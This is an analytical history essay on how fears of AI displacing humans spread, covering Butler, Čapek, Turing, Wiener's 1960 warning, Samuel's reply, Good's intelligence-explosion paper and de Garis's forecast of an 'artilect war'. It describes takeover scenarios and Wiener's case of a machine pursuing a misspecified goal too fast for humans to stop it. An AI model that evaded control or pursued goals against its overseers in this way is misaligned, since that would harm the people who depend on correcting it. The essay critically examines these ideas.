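# How concern that AI could displace humans as the dominant species reached the public, 1863 to 2026

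## The staged account and how to test it

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis uses the term "species dominance" for the question of whether humans or machines will be the most powerful kind of being on Earth. Writers have raised the question in print since at least 1863, decades before anyone built an electronic computer. The worry has stayed much the same: machines that outthink people might take control from them, push them aside or kill them. There is a common account of how this worry spread from a handful of writers to newspapers, opinion polls and governments.

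The staged account is the common answer: awareness passed from a few lone thinkers to advocacy groups, and then to the mass media and, with them, the general public. The early thinkers usually named are I. J. Good, a British mathematician writing in the 1960s, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist writing in the 1980s. The advocacy groups include Humanity Plus, a membership organisation for people who want technology to improve human bodies and minds. The phrase "species dominance" and much of this account come from de Garis, though his own sequence in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) does not include advocacy groups.

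De Garis calls a machine far more intelligent than any human an artilect, short for "artificial intellect". Most people now say superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word as the title of a 2014 book. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) noted in a Gresham College lecture that the book was a best-seller and had been applauded by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking.

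A superintelligence need only be well ahead of people, but the artilect de Garis imagines would be far more powerful. He estimates its capacity in a 2008 conference paper that shares its title with his book, *The Artilect War*. He gives the human brain 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections, each signalling at about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. A hand-held object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ of a second), the object would process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² bits a second. De Garis expected storage at one bit per atom by about 2020, but no hand-held device comes close. The calculation also measures raw switching speed, not intelligence. De Garis acknowledges that so fast a machine would still need a brain's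 organisation, which he left to future neuroscience to discover.

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits. In 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), de Garis describes its followers as wanting greater intelligence and longer, healthier lives. He broke with them that year because he believed machines would overwhelm humanity rather than augment it. A person can be a transhumanist without fearing machines, which matters for any history that says transhumanist groups spread the warning about AI.

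### The man who named the question

De Garis came to the subject as an engineer. Born in Australia in 1947, he took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, worked with computers in industry, got bored, and at 40 went back to university in Brussels for a doctorate in AI. By his own account, he bred neural networks (webs of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells) instead of designing them as other engineers would. He might start with a hundred random strings of ones and zeros, build a network from each, and measure how well it did a task, such as making a pair of stick legs walk across a screen. He then copied the strings that produced the best networks, with small random changes, deleted the rest, and repeated the cycle for hundreds of generations.

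In 1993, at a laboratory in Kyoto, de Garis began announcing that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001, the special-purpose computer the engineer Michael Korkin had built for him could handle about 75 million, and de Garis conceded that he still had no artificial brain to show. He moved to Utah and then to universities in Xiamen and Wuhan, where he had a four-year grant of 3 million yuan for another attempt. He retired in 2010.

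De Garis's method of breeding networks shaped his warning. An engineer can breed a network without understanding how it works, and de Garis usually did not try to find out. He argued that a machine bred this way, with human intelligence or more, would be too complex for anyone to predict, so its makers could learn whether it was dangerous only by running it. By then it might be too late.

De Garis calls the two sides of the argument he expects Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to prevent them. For a Cosmist, stopping evolution at the human level would be a "cosmic tragedy", and avoiding it is worth some risk of human extinction. Terrans think no such risk is acceptable. A third camp, the Cyborgs, would add components to their own brains and become artilects themselves. De Garis doubts that this would calm anybody, since a Terran would see an advanced Cyborg as only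 an artilect with a human face.

For about ten years he presented the two cases evenly, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking everyone else to choose when he had not. He then said he was a Cosmist at heart but described his public role as Terran, because he was trying to raise the alarm. He kept building, arguing that useful machines would arrive decades before dangerous ones and that the decision to stop could wait.

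He also knew how to get on television. In the 1980s he had campaigned for "masculism", his men's counterpart to feminism, and he claimed more than 150 media appearances in half a dozen countries. He wrote that the campaign taught him he could push a new ideology to the media. He later published antisemitic writings that damaged his standing, but people still interview him. In June 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, posted a 90-minute conversation with him.

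### From the experts to the war

De Garis wrote in 2001 that intellectuals and "techno-visionaries" like himself would begin the debate, journalists would join later, and the general public would come last. He thought most people would at first ignore the visionaries as too wacky, but that better telecommunications would let an interested minority of specialists find one another. He expected a vigorous debate among intellectuals well within the decade 2000 to 2010, and one of the main aims of his book was to make sure this happened.

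The sequence began as a forecast by Hugo de Garis, who was working to bring it about. He expected a book to acquaint journalists with the problem, and the journalists to write about it for the reading public. Television and radio would then reach the half of the population that, by his estimate, does not read books. He expected a Hollywood blockbuster to have the most effect. By June 2012 he was consulting on a film, according to Singularity Weblog's profile *Hugo de Garis on AI*, which gave 2014 as the year by which species dominance should be a mainstream topic. The staged account could still be true, but his own press appearances are poor evidence for it, since he sought them to move the story along.

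The 2001 text also contains a different mechanism, which the three-phase version leaves out. De Garis imagined household robots that improved with every model. Their owners would joke about the early ones, then notice the gap closing and ask, "Just how smart will they let these machines get?" In this account, the debate shifts to the public because of what people see in their own homes. If the press spreads the idea, public concern should follow coverage, but if products spread it, concern should follow their use and could jump without any prior campaign.

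The 2008 conference paper continues the sequence. As machines grow smarter each year, the debate spreads from what de Garis calls the "intellectual technocrats" to the general public. The gap between robots and people narrows, political parties form around the three camps, and the exchanges get less polite. As alarm turns into panic, opponents assassinate the heads of companies that build artificial brains and burn and sabotage robot factories.

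The Terrans know that they could not defeat a finished artilect, so they strike before one is built. They seize the world government, which de Garis thinks will probably exist by the middle of the century, and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists have followed the same arguments and armed themselves. They fight back, and the war kills billions.

Humans fight on both sides of this war. In an interview with Vice, de Garis rejected what he called the "Terminator scenario" of people against machines, because he thought people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. He compared the division between the two human sides to the one between capitalism and communism.

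De Garis takes his death toll from a graph with three historical points: about 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extends the line to the late 21st century and reads off a figure in the billions. Three wars are too few to predict a fourth reliably. The graph also includes nothing about AI, so it would give the same toll for a war with any other cause.

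The early steps are easier to check, and de Garis's own writing provides one check. In 2001 he expected the issue to spread within a few years from mostly academic audiences to a wider public, including people from politics, religion and defence. In 2008 he wrote that the debate had begun in China and the English-speaking countries, but that it had hardly spread beyond the technocrats and most philosophers did not know of it. By his own account, the move from experts to the public was slower than he had expected.

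### A show of hands

De Garis usually ends his talks with a vote. He asks the audience whether they feel humanity should build artilects despite the risk that these might one day decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10 per cent Cosmists and 90 per cent Terrans, but he reports that the vote usually splits around 50/50, with some audiences at 60/40 and others at 40/60. He concludes that such an even split will make the conflict more bitter.

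The votes cannot support that conclusion. People who attend talks about godlike machines are not a representative sample of the public. They vote just after listening to a speaker who calls himself a Cosmist at heart, and the vote uses his terms, with no option for people who are unsure or who doubt such machines are possible. De Garis does not say how many talks he gave, in how many places, or to how many people.

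In the same passage he also remarks that most people are, like himself, "highly ambivalent" about building artilects. People who each feel torn may well split evenly when a speaker makes them vote yes or no, so an even split is weak evidence of two opposing armies. At most, the votes suggest that a warning of extinction does not by itself turn an audience against the project.

### Stated, reported, believed, acted on

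The staged account is hard to test largely because "awareness" can mean that someone has stated an idea, that the press has reported it, that people believe it, or that somebody has acted on it. For example, de Garis stated his question in a journal article, de Garis (1989), *What If AI Succeeds?*, which asked who or what would be the dominant species on the planet. Television reported his fears in 2000, when he told the Discovery Channel that he was glad to be alive now and feared for his grandchildren.

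Convincing people was harder. When he pressed the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects, Singer replied that he could not decide between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". The 1989 article called for a world conference on the question. If a government had convened one, that would have counted as acting on the idea.

Each sense needs its own evidence. Newspaper counts measure reporting, surveys measure belief (or at least what people will say to an interviewer), and laws, budgets and halted projects show action. A rise in one need not bring a rise in the next. Millions of people can read that machines may displace them and enjoy the story without believing it, so the staged account could be right about reporting but wrong about belief.

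Besides giving an order of events, the staged account claims that awareness passed from thinkers to groups to the media, with each learning of the concern from the one before. Evidence for this would be groups citing the thinkers and journalists quoting the groups. The three could equally have reached the same idea separately, at different dates, perhaps because all of them could see computers improving.

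Mass attention before the advocacy groups existed would count heavily against the account, and fiction is the obvious place to look for it. Wilks called dangerous machines a staple of science fiction, with HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001* (1968), as the most famous case. He also argued that science fiction had helped to motivate the revival of the idea in Bostrom's book. If he is right, popular entertainment influenced the thinkers to some extent. The film came out well before the founding of Extropy Institute, which the editors' biographies in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), by More and Vita-More, describe as the first explicitly transhumanist organisation. Max More co-founded the institute, so the description is not independent, but a rival organisation would have to date from before 1968 to precede the film. HAL's fame shows that the idea had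 reached a mass public, but not that the public believed it.

The account would also be weaker if its early figures were not warning anyone, and Moravec is the hard case. According to a summary of Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 magazine profile, he expected robots to displace humans as the dominant form of life and called this both inevitable and desirable. The headline, which Elon University preserves in an archive of predictions, adds that he "isn't worried". The idea of displacement may well have spread through Moravec, but the concern did not, so someone later must have added it.

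Hindsight makes such chains look tidier than they were, because people who look back for predecessors tend to find the ones who suit them and pass over others who said much the same thing in a novel or a newspaper. Vinge arranged the history by decades before de Garis did. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that "very few" saw the prospect in the 1950s and that Good recognized some of its implications in the 1960s. His example from the 1950s is the mathematician John von Neumann, but he concedes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, not superhuman intellect.

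If attention rose and then fell back, that would also count against a version of the account in which each phase builds on the last, but not against de Garis's, which allowed for it in 2001. He wrote that if progress in building the machines stalled, intellectuals would run out of things to say and stop, while journalists hungry for a story would go on issuing dire predictions to an increasingly jaded public until some technical advance revived the debate. This is more realistic than a steady climb but much harder to refute, because a sequence that permits lulls and revivals at any point will fit almost any curve of press coverage. Researchers can still check whether each revival followed a technical advance, as he expected, or something else, such as a best-selling book or the involvement of a famous person.

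## Warnings from 1863 to 1960: Butler, Čapek, Turing and Wiener

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his twenties who had come to the colony in 1859 and read Darwin's *The Origin of Species* soon after he landed. Butler began by congratulating his generation on its mechanical improvements, then turned to thoughts about the future of the human race that might "humble our pride".

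Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace Butler's argument in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of early ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve. Butler argued that machines had advanced far faster than any animal or plant and were gaining "self-regulating, self-acting power". If this went on, he thought, people were making their own successors, and humans would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans.

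Butler thought the machines would probably treat people well, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. He thought humans might be better off tame than wild. This reassurance holds only while machines need people, and Butler went on to imagine a time when machines had reproductive organs of their own. He pointed out that machinery already helped to make machinery. The novelist and future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli had marvelled at machines making machines in *Coningsby* (1844). Butler applied Darwin's theory to the idea, reasoning that if machines make machines and the better designs survive, then machines evolve.

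Two years later, in another letter to *The Press*, "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), he argued nearly the opposite, describing machines as extensions of the human body that improve the people who use them. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) kept the idea that people and machines evolve together, but in it people lose more than they gain. Its three chapters on machines contain his fullest argument on the subject.

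Butler argued that machines can reproduce even though no engine gives birth to another. He said a complicated machine is more like a city or a society than a single animal, and that other machines had helped to produce nearly every machine in use. On this reasoning, an engine that needs an engineer still reproduces, as a plant does when it needs a bee to carry its pollen.

People also do the selecting, and they put enormous labour into making machines "breed better and better", as Butler put it, because they believe it is in their interest. He thought the machines benefited from a human weakness, the "grovelling preference" for material over spiritual interests. As machines took over more work, a strong body would matter less to survival, and he feared that the human body might become "purely rudimentary". By then people could not easily do without the machines, and this dependence would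 make them subordinate without any conquest.

The strongest part of Butler's argument is its account of the market. No buyer has to want humans to lose their place, since each improvement pays for itself and nobody decides on their combined effect. The weakest part is the step from complexity to mastery. A steam engine can be very intricate without having any purposes, and Butler did not explain how machines would acquire purposes of their own. People might come to depend on machines that have none, but the "beneficent rule" he described in 1863 would require machines that do.

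Butler had taken three positions in nine years, so he seems to have been trying out an idea rather than campaigning for one. There is also no count of how many people read the 1863 letter, which appeared in a local paper in a small colony. A 1935 article in *The Press*, archived on Papers Past as *Darwin Among the Machines*, called it the most notable of Butler's contributions. The staged account puts newspapers last, but a newspaper printed the question a century before the first of that account's lone thinkers.

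### Novels, magazines and a play

Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, had a similar idea at almost the same time. Around 1867 he described a machine to a Cambridge debating society. It had sensors and a "brain" of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels moved together, the band between them tightened, so the machine would learn to associate one thing with another. It might also make copies of itself that varied slightly, and the copies best at finding fuel would last longest. Marshall stated half of Butler's idea in full technical detail, but it had almost no effect. Few people heard him, and Taylor and Dorin report that the papers stayed out of the scientific literature until 1994.

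George Eliot reached more readers. Her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), includes a dialogue about self-reproducing machines that leave people unemployed and feeble in mind and body. Asked where he got these notions, the narrator replies that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". Butler thought she had taken them from *Erewhon*, though Taylor and Dorin say the truth is more complicated. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence. In his story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people have physically degenerated and live underground inside a global Machine that meets every bodily need. They die when its repair system breaks down.

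From the 1920s, American pulp magazines, cheap fiction monthlies with a growing readership, took up the theme repeatedly. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (*Weird Tales*, 1929), machines learn to design their own offspring and replace humanity as the next stage of evolution. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), self-designing machines live peacefully beside people until aliens attack. The machines win the war, but humanity does not survive it. The last two humans console themselves that "the children of men still live", and a reader could come away seeing the succession as a good outcome.

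The crystallographer J. D. Bernal openly favoured merging humans with machines. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) he called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and put his hopes in people who would replace their body parts with machinery. He thought the main obstacle was human psychology, including the "distaste and hatred" that mechanisation had already provoked. He also thought humanity might split into two species, one technological and one natural. De Garis later described a harsher version of this division, in which the two sides go to war.

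The Czech writer Karel Čapek brought the subject to the theatre with *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a play published in 1920 and first performed in 1921. In it, a factory mass-produces artificial workers from biochemical material. They look human, cost less than human labour and lack whatever their makers consider superfluous, such as feelings and the ability to reproduce. Robots do most of the work of making more robots, under a few human managers. Then a scientist experiments with giving them pain and irritability. The robots come to despise their masters, revolt and surround the factory.

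The only thing the people inside have to bargain with is the formula for the living material. The founder wrote it in a document that the company kept in a safe, and no other copy exists. Without the formula, the robots will die out when the present models fail. The climax is a struggle over that document. Of the early writers Taylor and Dorin discuss, only Čapek deals at any length with the possibility that humans might stay in charge by controlling how the machines reproduce.

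The play gave English the word "robot", which is good evidence that it travelled well beyond Prague but weaker evidence of how audiences understood it. Its robots are made of a kind of flesh and are closer to a servant class than to Butler's engines. A playgoer in the early 1920s could easily have taken their revolt for a story about factory owners and labour, or about what mass production does to people. Taylor and Dorin also place Čapek among the writers who saw artificial successors as a way for something human to outlast the species.

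Taylor and Dorin conclude that the most prominent theme in this literature is the fear that machines might displace humans as the dominant intelligent species. They searched mainly in English, and their list does not show how many people read the stories or worried afterwards. But people had been paying for fiction about this possibility for decades before the first electronic computers ran.

### Turing on the radio

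The British press began calling computers "electronic brains" almost as soon as they arrived. *The Times* used the phrase as a headline on 1 November 1946. Most of the computer builders disliked it, and several said so when five of them gave a series of BBC talks in May and June 1951. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, worked from the surviving transcripts because no recordings remain.

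The speakers kept returning to a remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. The Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree accepted it. Max Newman, who had started the computer project at Manchester, had doubts, because even the author of quite a short program could not always predict the course of its calculations. Alan Turing, speaking on 15 May, rejected the usual interpretation of the remark, saying that a machine does what we order but that we do not necessarily know what the consequences of our orders will be.

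He also defended the word "brain" as a description of what computers might become. Given the right program, a digital computer can replace any other calculating machine. If the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He thought that by the end of the century a computer could probably answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely difficult to tell from a person.

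Turing also mentioned the fear behind much of the resistance to the idea that machines could think. His talk was broadcast on national radio, and Jones found the only known review of it, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*. Armstrong repeated the question Turing attributed to people who disliked the idea, which was "where would we be?" if machines could think. Armstrong disliked the idea too, but he wrote that it did not frighten him. He objected instead that calling a machine's operations "thought" misused the word.

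The BBC broadcast these talks on the Third Programme, its network for serious music, literature and ideas. A programme there drew about 90,000 listeners in 1949 and apparently not many more in the following years, while popular programmes on the other two networks drew a few million. The Third's listeners included a disproportionate number of academics and artists, although a 1949 survey classed 35 per cent of them as working class. The BBC repeated Turing's talk on 3 July.

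Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher at Harrow, heard the broadcast and immediately wrote Turing a four-page letter. He liked Turing's suggestion that getting a machine to think would resemble teaching. The talk's most definite known effect was to encourage Strachey to work on computers, and he later founded a programming research group at Oxford.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that once machine thinking had begun, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing did not sound particularly alarmed. He joked that intellectuals, who would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines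 were saying.

Turing's plainest statement that machines would take over may have reached a very large radio audience, or only a room of people in Manchester. The philosopher Jack Copeland says in his introduction to the text that Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme on the BBC's Home Service. The Home Service had 39 per cent of the BBC's radio audience in 1949, while the Third Programme had 1 per cent. Jones, however, credits Turing with only two broadcasts about computers, the May talk and a panel discussion in January 1952.

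Most of the BBC's talks on these machines did not address the displacement of humans. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, Jones (2016) surveyed the broadcasts from 1946 to 1956 and found physicists, engineers, brain surgeons and philosophers arguing over whether a machine could think. He knew of only one speaker, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who recognised that computers might raise social problems. Wiener warned on 30 April 1951 that a few people could make quick fortunes from automatic factories while their former employees had no jobs.

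### Wiener's article

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made it his duty to publicize the dangers of the new technology. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his decision to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity". In 1949, *The New York Times* asked him for an essay on the machine age, turned down two drafts, and suggested merging them. He declined, so readers that year did not see his closing warning that "we can be arrogant and die", which Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces.

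Wiener lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the association's journal, *Science*, printed an adapted version on 6 May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with Butler. Wiener wrote that many people had dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it is doing. He thought both assumptions were wrong.

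His first reason was speed. Given enough time, we may be able to understand any machine we build, but the machine may finish its task before we understand it, and our criticism would then come too late to be useful. Similarly, a driver who saw the road only after a long delay would hit a wall before he could react. A machine that is faster than its operator can create this problem even if it is no more intelligent.

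Learning makes the problem worse, and Wiener's example was a checkers (draughts) program developed at IBM. A simple program scores each possible move on features such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, gives each feature a fixed weight, and plays the highest-scoring move. The learning program also stopped from time to time to review its past games and look for the weights that best separated wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame, and Wiener conceded that the brain would long remain better at some level of thinking. But the programmer no longer knew why the program made many of its moves, and so could not foresee where they would lead.

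Wiener then considered using the same kind of machine for nuclear war instead of checkers. Its makers could not train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably leave humanity "already wiped out", so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

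Wiener argued that people cannot rely on intervening to prevent this, because they need information as well as a switch. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The sorcerer's apprentice likewise could not control his broom. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 on a magic talisman and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A machine, like the magic in such tales, carries out instructions literally. Wiener concluded that if we cannot stop a machine in time, we had better be sure that we have given it the purpose we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

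Wiener also drew on an older argument about slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener held that the two do not go together. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters. He wrote that as machines operated at a higher level, the machine dominance Butler foresaw would come "nearer and nearer".

### Samuel's answer

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist whose checkers program Wiener had used as evidence, disagreed in a reply published in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from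 them by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Much of Samuel's reply is true, but it does not refute Wiener's main argument. In "The Monkey's Paw", the father asks for £200 and gets £200, so nothing comes out that he did not put in. Wiener's war machine needs no will either, only the sort of subsidiary intention that Samuel allowed for. If told to win on points, it may derive a plan that sacrifices the country. Turing had answered Samuel's general point on the radio nine years earlier, when he separated giving an order from knowing what it will lead to. Samuel's final choice would not have troubled Turing either, because he was quite ready to suppose that the brain is a sort of machine.

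Samuel also claimed that a machine cannot do such things until someone has instructed it how to proceed. His own program already fit this claim poorly, because he had told it how to adjust its weights but not which weights to adopt. Of his claims, this is the least convincing today, because engineers now train systems with billions of weights that nobody chooses by hand.

Wiener's argument that intelligence and obedience conflict is stronger for slaves than for machines. A Greek philosopher enslaved in a Roman household had interests of his own before anyone gave him an order, but Wiener did not say where a machine would get such interests, so his argument rests almost entirely on the comparison. A machine that pursues the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop is out of control without wanting to be. That is dangerous, but it is different from machines ruling humans, as Butler imagined.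 Wiener conflated the two, which made him easier to dismiss.

One of Wiener's examples is also weak. He imagined an automatic bottle factory, set to maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. This is a failure of management, because the owner had six months to notice the unsold bottles. Wiener's argument depends on systems that act faster than people can follow, and it still holds for those systems.

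Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He had not softened nearly two decades later, when he called Wiener's later views an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified" in comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani (Samuel, 1981). Twenty years without the harm Wiener feared are some evidence for Samuel's view, but not much. Samuel noted in the same comments that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realised, so the conditions for the danger had hardly arrived.

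Those comments also show how close the two men's views were. Samuel quoted with approval Wiener's statement from 1952, when Wiener was less worried, that the dangers of the machine were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener's 1960 article can be read as a warning about the same danger with faster machines. Both men thought the fault would lie with people. Samuel took this as a reason to stop blaming computers, while it made Wiener afraid of what people would ask computers to do.

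Newspapers eagerly covered the dispute. Freethink reproduces a clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil" and another, from 1960, in which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains will not take over the world. Reporters presented Wiener as a better-educated version of Butler. The article comes from Pessimists Archive, which collects past panics about technology and so was looking for alarm. A few clippings also cannot show how widely the story ran. They do show that the press reported a scientist's warning and an industry rebuttal in the same year, without an advocacy group acting as an intermediary.

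By October 1964, the business magazine *Fortune* was treating the fear as widely shared. I. J. Good published the paper that usually opens the staged account the following year. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, began by telling executives that people had feared being overwhelmed by their own devices ever since the human race "emerged from the mists of time". His examples were the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids in science-fiction magazines.

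## I. J. Good's paper of 1965

Irving John (Jack) Good was a British statistician who broke German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. He first worked there in a section headed by Alan Turing, with whom he played chess and Go and discussed whether a machine could be intelligent. Butler, Turing and Wiener had all written that machines might get the better of people. Good added a reason why machines that reached human ability might soon go far beyond it.

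Good said in an interview with Banks (1996), *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had prompted his paper. The Perceptron was Frank Rosenblatt's early machine for learning visual patterns, which Good evaluated for IBM in the late 1950s. Hebb had proposed that brain cells learn by strengthening the connections between cells that are active together. Good thought that a network of artificial neurons was as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine. He suggested that the neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters, which would save an enormous amount of wiring.

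Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) came out in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. According to his note on its origin, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. Most of the paper's fifty-odd pages are about the brain, including some twenty on groups of brain cells that work together. The passage that later made it famous comes from a section of about four pages on what ultraintelligent machines would be worth.

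### From one machine to the next

Good calls a machine ultraintelligent if it can far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

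The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained how the process repeats. A machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, as long as each machine does what it is capable of.

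Chalmers divided the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, if there is, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. The third is that, if that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's definition makes it easy to overlook how much the argument depends on the early steps, because he starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone. People are well behind before his explosion begins, and the hard part is building such a machine.

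Good argued for this in reply to B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer who had said there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The filmmaker James Barrat quotes this reply in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*.

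Good (1962) had given a longer version of the same estimate in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

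The last step on this ladder is plausible for brains, since Newton's was not built very differently from anyone else's. It is much less clear that engineers who had built a machine as intelligent as an average person would need little more work to match Newton, or that they could get from a lizard's intelligence to a baby's mainly by spending more money. Good offered no data for either claim.

The idea of machines improving machines was older than Good's paper. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), compiled a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* for the discussion site LessWrong. It includes a 1949 lecture in which John von Neumann said that above a certain level of complexity the construction of automata could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more capable than itself. Good had made his own version of the argument in a 1959 lecture for IBM.

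Later writers often combined Good's argument with one about speed. Chalmers credits the speed argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In Yudkowsky's version, computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 4, so in theory an endless series of doublings fits into four years, though the laws of physics would cut the series short. Chalmers points out that the two arguments are logically independent, because a machine can think faster without having better ideas.

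### Where the argument can fail

Each machine could be more intelligent than its designer without causing an intelligence explosion. For example, a machine that scores 100 on some scale of intelligence might design one that scores 110. If that machine designs one that scores 115, and each later gain is again half the previous one, no machine will ever reach 120. Gains that shrink this quickly would prevent an explosion, and Good did not rule them out. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph and treats the returns from using intelligence to produce more intelligence as an open problem.

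The pace of progress also depends on how long it takes to build and test each new machine, as well as on the designer's intelligence. If a new design takes nine months of thinking and three months of building and testing, a designer that thought infinitely fast would still need the three months, so progress would be only four times as fast. A cleverer designer might shorten those three months by needing fewer tests or building a faster factory.

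Good had considered possible limits in 1962. He allowed that machines might have a "ceiling" and be very useful but only modestly intelligent, with an immense memory. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired. In that case, he placed his hopes for explosive progress in specially bred human geniuses. He also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", as a business or a country can grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but gave no reason.

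Good's associate editor, A. J. Mayne (named in Good's curriculum vitae, Good 2004), was not persuaded. In a note in square brackets at the end of the 1962 essay, Mayne wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. His point is sound, but his example was psychical research, which may have made no decisive progress because there is nothing to find.

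Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to build a much better one to replace it, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers counts such disinclination among what he calls defeaters, which stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. His other defeaters include deliberate prevention and disasters such as nuclear war. He also notes that the argument assumes intelligence can be compared across systems. If intelligence is instead a bundle of different skills, a machine might far surpass people at some and still be poor at designing machines.

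The argument does not depend on the machine being conscious. Good pointed out that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make the same point with chess programs.

### The forecast

Good was an early advocate of treating probability as a degree of belief, and he gave his forecast in those terms. According to *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on the website organism.earth, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978, so he had become more cautious by the time the paper appeared.

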